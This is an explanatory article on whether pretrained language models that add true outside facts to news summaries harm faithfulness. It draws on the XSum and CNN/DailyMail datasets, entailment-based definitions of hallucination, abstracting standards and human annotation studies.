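# Outside knowledge in abstractive summarisation: what pretrained language models gain from it and whether faithfulness suffers

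## Summarisation, pretraining, and the difference between faithful and factual

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main content. Programs have done this since the 1950s, for most of that time by selecting sentences from the original. Current systems write new sentences, and nearly all use language models trained beforehand on very large collections of text. These models can add claims that the original text does not contain. Many of these claims are wrong, but some are correct, and researchers disagree about whether a correct addition spoils a summary or improves it.

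Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) give a typical example in *Hallucinated but Factual!*. The dataset they used leaves out the opening sentence of a BBC article from September 2015 about refugee quotas, and the remaining text refers to a politician only as "Mr Juncker". BART, a language model from Facebook, began its summary of that text with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The office and first name are correct, but neither was in the text BART received.

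### From copying sentences to writing them

An extractive summariser copies sentences or passages from the source document, while an abstractive summariser writes its own sentences. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) illustrates both with a news article about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda. The extractive summary is three whole sentences from the article, and the abstractive one combines facts from different paragraphs in new wording. Copying keeps a summary close to what the document supports, but leads to repetition and abrupt joins. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) points out that only abstractive summarisation can paraphrase, generalise and use real-world knowledge.

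An abstractive model produces a summary one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, D; θ)

Here D is the source document, w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the words of the summary so far, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A fact in the summary can therefore come from either D or θ. The usual training objective does not distinguish between the two, because it raises the probability of the words in a human-written summary wherever the writer got them. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) observed in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this objective therefore does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to the document.

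Pretraining is the first and largest part of that training. The model learns to predict missing or next words in an enormous corpus, without needing any summaries. A model that learns to predict the word before "Juncker" in thousands of news stories will end up with weights that make "Jean-Claude" likely. Facts held in the weights this way are stored knowledge, which most papers call "parametric knowledge" because weights are also called parameters.

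Developers can adapt a pretrained model to summarisation by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on pairs of documents and summaries. BART and Google's PEGASUS are the fine-tuned summarisers that appear most often in this research. A fine-tuned model learns from these pairs what a summary normally contains, and it learns to add facts if the training summaries do. Since GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, users can instead prompt a large language model with a document and an instruction to summarise it, perhaps with a few examples, without changing the model's weights. The model then relies only on the prompt and its earlier training.

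Summarisers without pretraining learned only from document-summary pairs, so they had little world knowledge to add. But Maynez and colleagues describe pretrained text generators as "even better at capturing world knowledge". When some of the unsupported facts in summaries turned out to be true, researchers had to decide whether to keep counting them as errors.

### XSum, CNN/DailyMail and ROUGE

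Most of the evidence comes from two collections of news articles. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the first, XSum, which contains 226,711 archived BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author. The researchers used this sentence as the reference summary, the human-written text a model's output is compared against, and the rest of the article as the source document. They split the pairs at random into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing.

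This was an easy way to get a great many summaries, but it removed information from the articles. Journalists introduce a person in full the first time and use the surname after that. The BBC's *Migrant crisis* article, the source of the Juncker example, starts "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker has announced plans". The rest of the article never gives his first name or office, so removing the opening sentence removes those facts from the document, while the reference summary keeps them. This mismatch is called source-reference divergence, and a model fine-tuned on XSum is trained on many examples of it. The summary alone is therefore not enough to tell whether BART learned "Jean-Claude" in pretraining or from the opening sentences of other BBC articles in XSum.

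The second collection, CNN/DailyMail, has 287,226 training pairs. Its summaries run to several sentences and stay closer to the wording of the articles, as the measurements by Narayan and colleagues show:

| | XSum | CNN | DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length (words) | 431 | 761 | 653 |
| Average summary length (words) | 23 | 46 | 55 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 36% | 17% | 17% |
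| Two-word sequences absent from the article | 83% | 54% | 54% |

These percentages measure rewording as well as outside knowledge, because a summary that uses "killed" where the article has "died" also raises them. Some CNN/DailyMail reference summaries also contain facts that are missing from their articles. In the Wallenda example, the reference summary says that the performer's great-grandfather died in 1978 and that a walk in Chicago was a live television event. Neither fact appears in the article as Zhang and colleagues print it.

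For a long time the standard score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words that a generated summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Papers usually report an F-score, which for ROUGE-1 is

2 × (shared words) ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

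multiplied by 100. The BBC's opening sentence has 23 words, if "Jean-Claude" and "Europe's" count as one each. Take the summary "Mr Juncker has announced plans for the migrant crisis". It has nine words and shares six with the reference, for a score of 37.5. Replace "Mr Juncker" with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" and the score jumps to 57.1. Now get the first name wrong and write "Jean-Marc". The score is 51.4, still far above that of the version with no outside facts at all.

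ROUGE behaves this way because it is calculated without the document. When Maynez and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with human judgements of whether summaries kept to their documents, the rank correlation was only 0.197, where 1 would be perfect agreement. ROUGE also penalises synonyms and rewards different things on different datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, See and colleagues found that copying an article's first three sentences scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1, slightly better than their best model at 39.53. On XSum, copying the first remaining sentence of an article scores 16.30. To score well on XSum, a model has to do more than copy the text, and one way to do so is to add the same information the journalist added.

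### Faithful and factual

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source document supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. A statement can be both, neither, or only one of the two, and the Juncker article provides examples of all four combinations. A member of the European Parliament heckled Juncker during his speech, and Juncker called the remarks "worthless". An early version of the article named the heckler as Nigel Farage, the leader of the British party UKIP. The BBC later corrected the name to David Coburn, Farage's party colleague, whom HuffPost (2015) also identified as the heckler.

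| Statement in the summary | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Juncker told the European Parliament it was not a time to take fright. | yes | yes |
| Jean-Claude Juncker told the European Parliament it was not a time to take fright. | no | yes |
| Mr Juncker dismissed a heckle from Nigel Farage. (Source: the uncorrected article.) | yes | no |
| Jean-Marc Juncker told the European Parliament it was not a time to take fright. | no | no |

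Studies of news summaries tend to leave out the third row. For instance, in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) assume that the source articles are correct, so no summary can be faithful but false. This assumption is reasonable when nobody can check thousands of articles, though the Farage mistake shows that it can be wrong.

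The original papers use "factual" in different senses, which can mislead readers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that some researchers treat the source document as the "fact". These researchers call a summary "factual" where others would call it faithful, and they would count "Jean-Claude" as a factual error.

### Hallucinations, true additions and false additions

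In summarisation research, a hallucination is content in a summary that the document does not support, whether or not it is true. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. Maynez and colleagues distinguished two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document. For example, the Juncker article reports that he proposes to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers and that Australia will take 12,000 Syrian refugees. A summary in which Juncker proposes to distribute 12,000 asylum seekers would be an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the document neither states nor implies, such as the first name.

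Extrinsic hallucinations divide again, by whether they are true. Logical notation makes the division exact. Write D ⊨ s, "D entails s", if the statement s must be true whenever the document D is true. Let E stand for outside knowledge, the facts about the world that D does not state, and let D ∪ E be the two taken together. Then:

- s is **faithful** if D ⊨ s.
- s is a **true addition** if D ⊭ s but D ∪ E ⊨ s. Papers call this a factual hallucination. "Jean-Claude Juncker told the European Parliament it was not a time to take fright" needs both sources: D supplies the speech, and E supplies the speaker's first name.
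- s is a **false addition** if D ∪ E ⊭ s and D does not contradict s. "Jean-Marc" qualifies, because a document that has only "Mr Juncker" is compatible with any first name.
- s is an **intrinsic hallucination**, in the plainest case, if D contradicts s, that is, D ⊨ ¬s. The 12,000 asylum seekers belong here.

Real sentences are harder to classify than this, including the Juncker example. The full article mentions that Juncker used an annual address to outline "the priorities of the European Commission". Many readers would infer that he runs it, but the article does not strictly entail this, and Cao and colleagues treat his office as a true addition, just like his first name. Maynez and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which an article mentions both Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting them, and a journalist writes "President Obama". They class this as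 intrinsic because both parts come from the document. Juncker's first name is therefore a clearer example of outside knowledge than his office.

E is also hard to apply in practice. In the formula it contains every relevant fact, but human annotators have only Wikipedia, a search engine and limited time. The annotators working with Cao and colleagues labelled a name or number non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. Some additions that a study counts as false may therefore be true but obscure.

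The formula fails when the document is wrong. Suppose a model summarises the uncorrected BBC article and names Coburn as the heckler. The statement is true, but it contradicts the document. D and E are now inconsistent, and in classical logic an inconsistent set of statements entails everything, so D ∪ E ⊨ s holds for every s. Cases in which the document contradicts a model's stored knowledge are called knowledge conflicts, and they need an extra rule about which source takes precedence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, call such a rule a conflict policy, and in their worked example of summarisation the document always takes precedence. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, also give the document precedence in an example where it places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the document places them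 has hallucinated, even though the Games were actually held there.

Definitions have changed since 2020, so comparing percentages from different papers is risky. Ji and colleagues narrowed "intrinsic" to outright contradiction of the source. Bang and colleagues redefined "extrinsic" as content inconsistent with the model's training data, and put statements absent from the input under "intrinsic". Read literally, that definition makes "Jean-Claude" an intrinsic hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes its extrinsic tests from Bang and colleagues' benchmark. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls content extrinsic only if no accessible source can verify it, so "Jean-Claude" would not be a hallucination at all. But the paper later counts any ungrounded content in faithful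 summarisation as extrinsic hallucination.

A summary can be held to one of two standards. Closed-domain faithfulness requires the source document D to entail every statement s in the summary (D ⊨ s), so adding "Jean-Claude" is an error even if it is true. The looser standard requires only that the document and outside knowledge E together entail s (D ∪ E ⊨ s), which allows true additions. Maynez and colleagues favoured the looser standard in 2020, while noting that the field had no consensus.

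## The arguments for and against adding outside facts

Maynez and colleagues conditionally support outside knowledge, calling hallucinations "acceptable if they lead to better summaries that are factual". Cao and colleagues similarly argue that hallucinations "are not always undesirable", because many true additions give readers knowledge they need to understand the summary.

### The case for adding facts

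Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People use background knowledge when they summarise.
2. Pretraining stores much of the same knowledge in a model's weights.
3. A model can recall the right fact and put it in the right place.
4. Readers are better off with the fact than without it.

All four premises are empirical, and any of them could be false. The conclusion that models should add true facts also depends on the premise that a summary's purpose is to inform people about the world, not only about the document, and no experiment can settle whether that is true.

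For the claim about people, Maynez and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology chapter by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch and a 1983 study by Brown and Day of how people learn to summarise. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) set out the theory behind the chapter at greater length in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, proposing that readers reduce a text to its gist by deleting details, generalising, and replacing several statements with one that covers them all. If a woman in a story reads a menu, orders soup and pays, a reader can shorten this to "she ate in a restaurant", but only by knowing what people do in restaurants.

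This is weaker support for adding "Jean-Claude" than it may seem. Kintsch and van Dijk require the text to imply the gist once the reader has filled in what the writer left out as obvious, and nothing in a text about "Mr Juncker" implies his first name. They do let readers add missing information that the readers' own goals call for, such as a study's purpose when the introduction doesn't give it. They also describe people adding details when they have forgotten part of a text. For example, someone who remembers only that Peter went to Paris by train may add that he went into the station to buy a ticket. Such guesses can be "plausible but wrong", so the human precedent for adding facts includes adding false ones.

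An example closer to the Juncker one comes from *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022), which discusses a BBC report of a fire at "Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington". The reference summary places the fire at a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, though the source document contains neither fact. The researchers looked for such facts in Wikidata, a public database that links people, places and organisations. They found that 40.1% of the locations in XSum's reference summaries also appeared in the source documents. Including everything one Wikidata link away from a name in the document raised this to 59.8%, and following two more links added half a percentage point. Dong and colleagues conclude that human writers draw on outside knowledge when they summarise. However, XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which journalists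 write to begin the article rather than to summarise the rest of it.

Pretraining almost certainly stores facts of this kind, but recalling them correctly is harder. Maynez and colleagues show a fine-tuned GPT model's summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen to run for Mayor of London. The summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which was not in the article, but in the same sentence it called him "Zac Goldwin" and described him as seeking to become Labour's candidate.

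Dong and colleagues tested recall more systematically. They blanked out the names in reference summaries and had T5, a Google language model, fill them in, given the article. T5 recovered 73.1% of the names absent from the article on XSum, but only 31.0% on a set of CNN/DailyMail articles whose summaries contain outside locations. A model with a built-in memory of facts did slightly better, at 77.5% and 33.8%. These figures count only matches with the journalist's choice, so some answers marked wrong may be true. But each blank marks where a fact belongs, a cue the model wouldn't have when writing a summary.

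Outside facts probably help readers. In the Wimblington example, few people outside the area know where the village is, and "Cambridgeshire" tells them in one word. Maynez and colleagues add that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience should reflect what that audience needs. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but only tests on readers can measure it.

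### The case against

Before correction, the summary in Dong and colleagues' example placed the fire at "a recycling centre in Oxfordshire". The sentence would read just as smoothly with the right county, and in either case nothing would show that the county had been added. A reader will reasonably assume that the BBC reported it. That belief is false even if the county is right, and if the county is wrong, the reader is also misinformed about the fire. This false belief about the source is the main objection to adding true facts, and it would remain even if models recalled facts more accurately.

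A summary should also preserve its source's mistakes. In *FaithBench*, a collection of annotated summaries by ten large language models, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a passage which claims that "water has a smell". A summary stating that water is odourless would be a hallucination, even though the statement is true. An editor or fact-checker who relied on that summary would not learn that the passage contains an error.

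The water example counts only against outside knowledge that contradicts the source. Adding "Jean-Claude" does not, so someone can consistently forbid a model to correct a document and still let it supply a first name. Bao and colleagues themselves label a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. The two cases are connected only if a model that adds facts freely also overrides documents more often, which experiments can test.

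Another objection is that a model told to work only from the user's text disobeys if it adds an outside fact, even if the fact is true. OpenAI has treated this restriction as the default for summaries, even when the user does not ask for it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human ratings to follow instructions. They class summarisation as a "closed-domain" task and report a hallucination rate on such tasks of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, without separating true additions from false ones.

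The instructions for the people who rated the final models treat outside facts inconsistently. Raters were told to penalise extra context under "helpful", except for "things like facts about the world", but to require under "truthful" that a summary use only information from the input. A rater who followed the truthfulness instruction strictly would mark "Jean-Claude" as a failure, even though the name is correct.

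### The attribution standard

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the demand for source support into a test that annotators can apply. They call it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement s, understood as of a time t, is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that

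"According to P, s."

For a summary, P is the source document. Annotators first read the summary alone to decide whether they can understand it. If they can, they see the document and judge whether it supports *all* the information in the summary, so one unsupported detail fails the whole summary. Annotators must also ignore whether the document is correct. If it says that water has a smell, "According to the passage, water has a smell" passes and "According to the passage, water is odourless" fails.

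The objection about misattribution is easy to see when a summary uses the phrase "according to". "According to the article, the fire was in Cambridgeshire" is false even if Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire, because the text T5 received did not include that information.

Human writers do badly on this test. Rashkin and colleagues applied it to 200 articles from CNN/DailyMail. Among the summaries that annotators could understand, 87.2% of those by BigBird, an abstractive model, were fully attributable, compared with 54.1% of the human-written references. The failures include distortions as well as additions, so the failure rate does not measure outside knowledge alone. Still, defenders of the standard have to say either that nearly half of these journalists' summaries are defective or that the journalists were doing a different job from the model's.

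### What professional abstracting standards require

The second answer has some support from people who write summaries for a living. ISO's *Documentation* (1976), the international standard for abstracts of publications, defines an abstract as an accurate representation of a document "without added interpretation or criticism" and states, "Do not include information or claims not contained in the document itself." The American equivalent, NISO's *Guidelines for Abstracts* (1997), contains the same sentence, and both standards derive from an American one of 1971. NISO reaffirmed its version in 2015. ISO kept its own after a review in 2020 and opened another review in October 2025.

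The rule applies even to true information. This weakens the argument that adding outside facts is acceptable because people do it naturally, since the standards forbid trained abstractors to do it. However, the standards were written mainly for scholarly and technical documents, and newspapers do not have to follow them.

Both standards also require an abstract to make sense to someone who has not seen the document. This usually doesn't conflict with keeping to the text, because a complete article introduces the people in it. But a summary of XSum's shortened Juncker article cannot both identify him fully and keep to the text. Some of the apparent need for outside knowledge on XSum therefore comes from how the dataset was built.

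Abstractors can add things openly. NISO recognises the "critical abstract", an uncommon type in which a specialist comments on the work's significance or style. It also lets abstracting services include extra details, such as "15 references", at the end of the abstract or in the bibliographic entry. And it allows "slanted" abstracts, which present the part of a document that matters to a specialised audience. These are close to the audience-targeted summary that Maynez and colleagues describe, except that the abstractor tailors them by selecting from the document.

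A language model could put Juncker's office in square brackets, as newspapers do when they clarify a quotation. The reader would get the fact and know that it came from outside the source text. This answers the objection about misattribution, but the bracketed fact could still be false, and adding it would still break an instruction to use only the text.

### Where inference ends and addition begins

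Documents entail very little by themselves. As Kintsch and van Dijk point out, writers leave out what they expect readers to supply, so understanding almost any text takes some outside knowledge. Additions are therefore harder to tell from inferences than both sides have so far assumed.

It helps to make that knowledge explicit. Let K be the part of outside knowledge E that a reader may use without anyone calling it an addition. The working standard is then

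D ∪ K ⊨ s.

The standard is literal closed-domain faithfulness if K is empty, and the looser standard if K is all of E. Everyone who annotates summaries uses some K in between, usually without writing it down. The cases below, from Rashkin and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and the Juncker article, need different amounts of K.

| Statement | What the document contains | What K must contain |
|---|---|---|
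| George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. | His birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date of "his debut solo album" (November 1968) | Subtraction, and the knowledge that "his" means Harrison's |
| The *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. | Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three named films | Addition, and the knowledge that these films make up the trilogy |
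| The fire was in Cambridgeshire. | The fire was in Wimblington. | The county Wimblington lies in |
| Juncker was President of the European Commission. | "Mr Juncker" gave an annual address on the Commission's priorities. | Who held the office in September 2015 |

Rashkin and colleagues accept Harrison's age as attributable, since anyone can check it from the two dates. The film example also requires arithmetic, but they list it as difficult mainly because a hearer has to know which films belong to the trilogy and assume that all three running times are for the cinema versions, when the text specifies this only for the first film.

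Whether readers can infer a geographical fact depends more on who they are. Someone who lives near Wimblington may not notice that the county is missing, while a reader abroad cannot infer it. The "generic hearer" in the AIS definition is supposed to remove such differences, but real annotators bring their own K. In a trial round, Bao and colleagues found that many of their passages about sport required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators lacked, so they removed those passages.

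Whether a job title is correct also depends on the date, so K needs to include dates for titles. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as President of the United States, whereas "the President" in an older news article may be someone else. Juncker left the Commission in 2019, so a model trained mostly on later text might call him a "former" President in a summary of a 2015 article, which is true today but misleading about the events described.

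Careful annotators can disagree even about names. Rashkin and colleagues compared their paid annotators with two experts from the research team, and in question answering most of the disagreements about attribution concerned how a text refers to someone. In one case an answer said "John Mayer" where the supporting sentence had only "Mayer". The annotators accepted it. The experts rejected it, although the same passage mentions "John Mayer items" a sentence later, so by their standard "Jean-Claude" would be rejected too.

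Bao and colleagues measured this disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.748 for summaries labelled either fully consistent or clearly unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when the researchers added benign hallucinations and counted them as acceptable, and to 0.58 when they also included a category for "questionable" ones. Most of the annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, and they had discussed their differences before the final count.

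K could reasonably include general knowledge and exclude facts about particular people, places and organisations. Using arithmetic or the habits of restaurant customers would then count as inference, while mentioning Cambridgeshire or Juncker's office would count as an addition. This fits Kintsch and van Dijk's account of how readers condense a text. The rule is imperfect, because "Paris is in France" is a fact about a particular place and hardly anyone would object to it in a summary. But it does exclude the facts that are disputed, which are specific ones that some readers know and others do not.

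### When an uncertain addition is worth making

Even if true additions are acceptable in principle, a model's additions are not certain to be true, so it needs a threshold for including them. The following calculation is an illustration with hypothetical values.

Let a true addition be worth b to the reader, let a false one cost c, and let leaving the fact out be worth zero. If the addition has probability p of being true, its expected value is

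pb − (1 − p)c.

This is positive when

p > c / (b + c).

If a false addition does as much harm as a true one does good (c = b), adding a fact does more good than harm on average when it is more than 50% likely to be true. This threshold rises to 75% if the harm is three times the good (c = 3b), and to 90% if it is nine times the good (c = 9b).

These thresholds are demanding. Human annotators of fine-tuned summarisers have found from under a tenth to about half of additions to be true. If every mismatch were false, T5's 73.1% on XSum's blanked-out names would clear the 50% threshold and just miss the 75% one. An average can mislead, however, because p applies to each addition separately. A model that is right half the time overall could still add facts usefully if it could distinguish its true additions from its false ones.

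The ratio of c to b also depends on what the summary is for. The rating instructions published by Ouyang and colleagues contain an informal version of the same trade-off. Raters should normally rank truthfulness above helpfulness, but they should prefer a much more helpful output that is only slightly less truthful, unless the task is in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. In those domains c is larger, so the threshold is higher.

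The calculation so far leaves out the objection about misattribution, since it treats a true addition as pure gain. To include it, let a be the cost of leading the reader to believe that the document contained the fact. A true addition is now worth b − a, and, with c covering all the harm from a false one, the threshold becomes

p > c / (b − a + c).

If c = 3b and a = b/2, the threshold rises from 75% to about 86%. If a = b, it reaches 100%, and adding the fact would gain nothing even if the model never made a mistake. Supporters of closed-domain faithfulness can be understood as believing that a is at least as large as b. Marking the addition in brackets would bring a close to zero, leaving only the risk that the fact is false.

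## Human annotation of summaries from fine-tuned models, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups had people compare summaries with their source documents and mark whatever the documents did not support. BertS2S, the best model in the first of these studies, has 136 million weights, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Developers have since moved from small fine-tuned summarisers to large language models that they only prompt, so the studies' error rates are no guide to current systems. But the studies also compare summarisers with and without pretraining, which would be hard to do today because every competitive summariser is now pretrained.

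### Five summaries of each article

Maynez and colleagues picked 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and gathered five one-sentence summaries of each. One was the BBC reference, and the others came from four models trained on XSum. Three of these models had no pretraining: PtGen, the copying model by See and colleagues; TConvS2S, which Narayan and colleagues built for XSum; and TranS2S, a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The fourth, BertS2S, is also a Transformer, but it starts from the weights of BERT, a Google model pretrained to fill in missing words.

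Three annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries next to its article, after practising in two pilot rounds. They marked every unsupported stretch of text and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

In a second round, annotators checked whether the unfaithful summaries were true. They could use the article, Wikipedia and Google Search, and had to find support for everything in the summary. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations* lists a single yes or no from each annotator for the whole sentence, so one wrong name made a summary false even if the other facts it added were correct. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators answered yes. The researchers presumed the references were factual and did not check them.

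| Percentage of summaries | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Either kind | Faithful | Unfaithful but true | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 5.4 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| BBC reference | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not checked | not checked |

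By this count the BBC's journalists were slightly less faithful than BertS2S, since 76.9% of their sentences contained something the rest of the article did not support, compared with 73.1% of BertS2S summaries. The models added unsupported content about as often as the journalists did, but the journalists presumably knew their facts, while the models were nearly always wrong. Only 10.7% of the BertS2S summaries with a hallucination were true (7.8 out of 73.1), compared with 5.8% for TranS2S and 3.5% for PtGen. Maynez and colleagues say that "over 90%" of BertS2S hallucinations were wrong, but their own figures give 89%.

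PtGen had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations and the most intrinsic ones. A copied word always comes from the article, but the model can still attach it to the wrong person or event.

The figures for faithfulness depend heavily on the rule that all three annotators must agree. The second round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 model summaries, but only about 1,530 contained a word that all three marked. The remaining 340 or so presumably had marks from one or two annotators, or marks in different places, and they count as faithful in the table. If a single annotator's mark had been enough, fewer than 7% of the models' summaries would have counted as faithful.

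### With and without pretraining

TranS2S and BertS2S have the same number of layers and width, and both were trained on XSum. TranS2S started with random weights and BertS2S with BERT's, so the difference between their results is a rough measure of what pretraining adds.

| Percentage of summaries | TranS2S | BertS2S | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 20.7 | 26.9 | 6.2 |
| Unfaithful but true | 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
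| Faithful or true | 25.3 | 34.7 | 9.4 |

Of the 9.4-point gain, 6.2 points were in faithfulness and the rest in true additions. Both rose together, whereas faithfulness should have fallen as true additions rose if stored knowledge drew a model away from its document. The unsupported stretches also shortened from an average of 7.4 words to 6.1, in summaries of about twenty words.

A few of the "unfaithful but true" summaries contained intrinsic hallucinations that happened to be correct, like the "President Obama" case. If we count only summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, the true ones still rose by 3.2 points, from 3.4% to 6.6%.

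With 500 articles, the two-to-one split between gains in faithfulness and gains in true additions is uncertain, though the overall improvement is much more secure. Treating the two models' summaries as independent samples gives rough 95% ranges of 1 to 11 points for faithfulness, 0 to 6 for true additions, and 4 to 15 for the total. At the strict 1% significance level they used, Maynez and colleagues report no significant difference between these two models in either intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations taken alone.

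The two Transformers differ in weight sharing as well as pretraining. *Leveraging Pre-trained Checkpoints for Sequence Generation Tasks* (Rothe, Narayan and Severyn, 2019) describes how they were built. TranS2S has separate weights for reading the article and for writing the summary, 221 million in total. BertS2S is smaller because it uses one set of BERT weights for both. Its better results therefore cannot be due to greater size, but they might be due to the shared weights.

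An experiment on another task makes this unlikely. Rothe and colleagues trained similar models to merge several sentences into one and scored the results out of 100. Models that started from BERT scored 89.3 with separate weights and 89.2 with shared ones, while a model with random weights scored 86.9. If summarisation works the same way, most of the improvement came from pretraining.

The gain in faithfulness appeared again with different annotators. For *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) took 250 XSum articles and hired three workers per summary on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers judged closed-domain faithfulness, and the majority judgement was used. BertS2S made errors in 83% of its summaries, the lowest rate of the four XSum models and about ten percentage points lower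 than the models without pretraining. The study cannot confirm the rise in true additions, because its annotators had no separate label for them.

Pagnoni and colleagues also annotated summaries of 250 CNN/DailyMail articles. Across all models, 43% of these summaries contained an error, compared with 92% on XSum. Maynez and colleagues had argued that a problem found on XSum must also affect datasets with longer summaries, because those are harder to write. Errors did occur on CNN/DailyMail, but less than half as often. A model could also do about as well there without pretraining. PtGen, which copies most of its text on that dataset, had errors in 26% of its summaries, compared with 27% for the pretrained BART.

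### Outside facts in the reference summaries

Models trained on XSum learned from references like those in the first table, so it matters how many of the references contain outside facts and what those facts are. Several groups counted them, each with its own method.

Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021), in *XL-Sum*, asked annotators whether each reference contained information that a reader could not infer from the article, and counted the reference if either of two annotators said yes. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, labelled 200 pairs from each dataset themselves and resolved disagreements by discussion. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, used software to find names in the references and look for them in the articles. The last row of the table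 is calculated from the number of training pairs they kept after removing every pair whose reference contained a name missing from the article.

| Who counted | What they counted | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | References with unsupported content | 77% | not studied |
| Hasan and colleagues | References with information a reader cannot infer | 72% | 25% |
| Tejaswin and colleagues | References with a name or other key fact missing from the article | 54% | 18% |
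| Xiao and Carenini | Training references with a name missing from the article | 79% | 63% |

In all four counts, most XSum references contain outside facts. The highest figure from human readers comes from the study that required three annotators to agree, which is odd because that rule should have produced the lowest. The annotators must have differed in how much they allowed a reader to infer (K in the previous section). Hasan and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to use no information from outside the article.

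The software counts of mismatched names are probably too high, because a program can treat "US" and "United States" as different names. Xiao and Carenini found that only 40% of the names in XSum references matched the article, but the figure was similar, 39%, for abstracts of scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv. Scientists summarising their own papers have little reason to add outside facts, so something else must cause most of those mismatches, perhaps technical terms that the software takes for names.

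The missing facts are mostly small. In XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles in 44 languages that Hasan and colleagues assembled, more than three quarters of the references with extra information had details like a first name, a job title or a spelled-out acronym. One reference had "President-elect Joe Biden" where the article never used "Joe", and another spelled out "NHS". "Jean-Claude" is the same kind of addition. The annotators also found no XSum reference that conflicted with its article, which fits the presumption that the journalists' additions were true.

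XL-Sum also shows how much the problem depends on the way researchers divide a web page into document and summary. Its English part comes from the BBC, like XSum, but only 37% of the references contained information that a reader could not infer from the article, about half the XSum figure. XL-Sum uses the paragraph that the BBC prints in bold as the summary, instead of the article's first line, and keeps picture captions in the document. The dataset's creators avoided the first line because it often contained details such as the author's name or the date of the last update. Very short articles remained a problem, and *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) excludes those under 100 words because their summaries so often contained extra information.

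An automatic check of XL-Sum in *mFACE* (2022) gave worse results than the human readers did. For all but three languages, a model trained to recognise entailment classified fewer than half of the training summaries as supported by their articles. The human readers found extra information in only 25% of the Arabic references. Unless the samples differed greatly, the model was rejecting many summaries that people would accept.

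The Wikidata search by Dong and colleagues, described in the previous section, matches names by their Wikidata identifiers, so it treats "US" and "United States" as the same place. Even so, about 60% of the places in XSum's references were missing from the articles. Following one Wikidata link reduced this to about 40%. For other types of name, as many as 79% were missing from the articles. On the CNN/DailyMail articles whose summaries mention an outside place, following one link raised the coverage of places from 52.3% to 65.4%.

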